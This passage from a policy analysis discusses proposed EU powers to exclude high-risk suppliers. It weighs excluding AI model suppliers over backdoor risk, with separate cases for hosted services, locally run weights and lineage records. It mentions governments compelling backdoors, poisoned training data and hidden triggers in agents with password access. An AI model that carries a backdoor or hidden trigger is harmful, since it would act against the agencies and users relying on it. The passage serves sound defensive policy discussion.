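The EU may also gain the power to exclude suppliers. On 20 January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act, which would let the Commission identify countries that pose serious cybersecurity concerns and restrict high-risk suppliers that those countries control. The restrictions would apply to important technology in the sectors that NIS2 covers, such as energy, transport, banking and public administration. The strictest rule would require mobile operators to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment from key parts of their networks within a fixed period.

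The proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act has no legal force unless the European Parliament and Council adopt it. Its main targets are makers of network equipment such as Huawei and ZTE, and it would affect an AI developer only if the restrictions covered the technology that contains the developer's model. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act cover how a company builds and maintains a product, but not whether a foreign government could put pressure on the company. The revised Cybersecurity Act would cover that risk, even if the product met every technical requirement.

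### Judging the supplier or the model

The case for excluding a supplier rests on facts that can't be learned from a model's files. An engineer can check that a model matches the developer's release, but not whether a government could order the developer to add a backdoor to the next one. Technical tests rarely reveal backdoors, so they offer little reassurance. If two models perform equally well and an agency can fully inspect neither, it makes sense to prefer the one whose developer is subject to the courts of a friendly country. The agency loses little by excluding a supplier when there are good alternatives.

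This argument is strongest for hosted services, because the supplier receives every question, can change the model without telling anyone and may have to hand over data under its own country's laws. It is much weaker for weights that an agency runs on an isolated computer, because the agency keeps its data and the model stays the same until someone replaces it. The model could still contain a backdoor, but so could a trusted company's model if an outsider had poisoned its training data.

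Bans are also hard to enforce because agencies cannot tell which base model many products use. They have to rely on lineage records, which suppliers often leave incomplete. A vendor that lists a DeepSeek model loses the sale, but one that writes "unknown" may not, so a ban on derived products can discourage the disclosure it depends on. Agencies could reduce this problem by refusing products whose base model the vendor can't or won't name.

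Governments also have no common test for which suppliers to trust. Brackett warns that policies will stall during implementation without agreement on how to judge whether AI infrastructure and supply chains can be trusted. The Czech exception for local models is a good starting point because it matches the restriction to the danger. Governments could ban a hosted service because of where its data goes, but allow isolated use of the same company's weights for low-risk work after testing. Banning the weights too is easier to defend for military systems or agents with access to passwords, where a hidden trigger could do far more harm.
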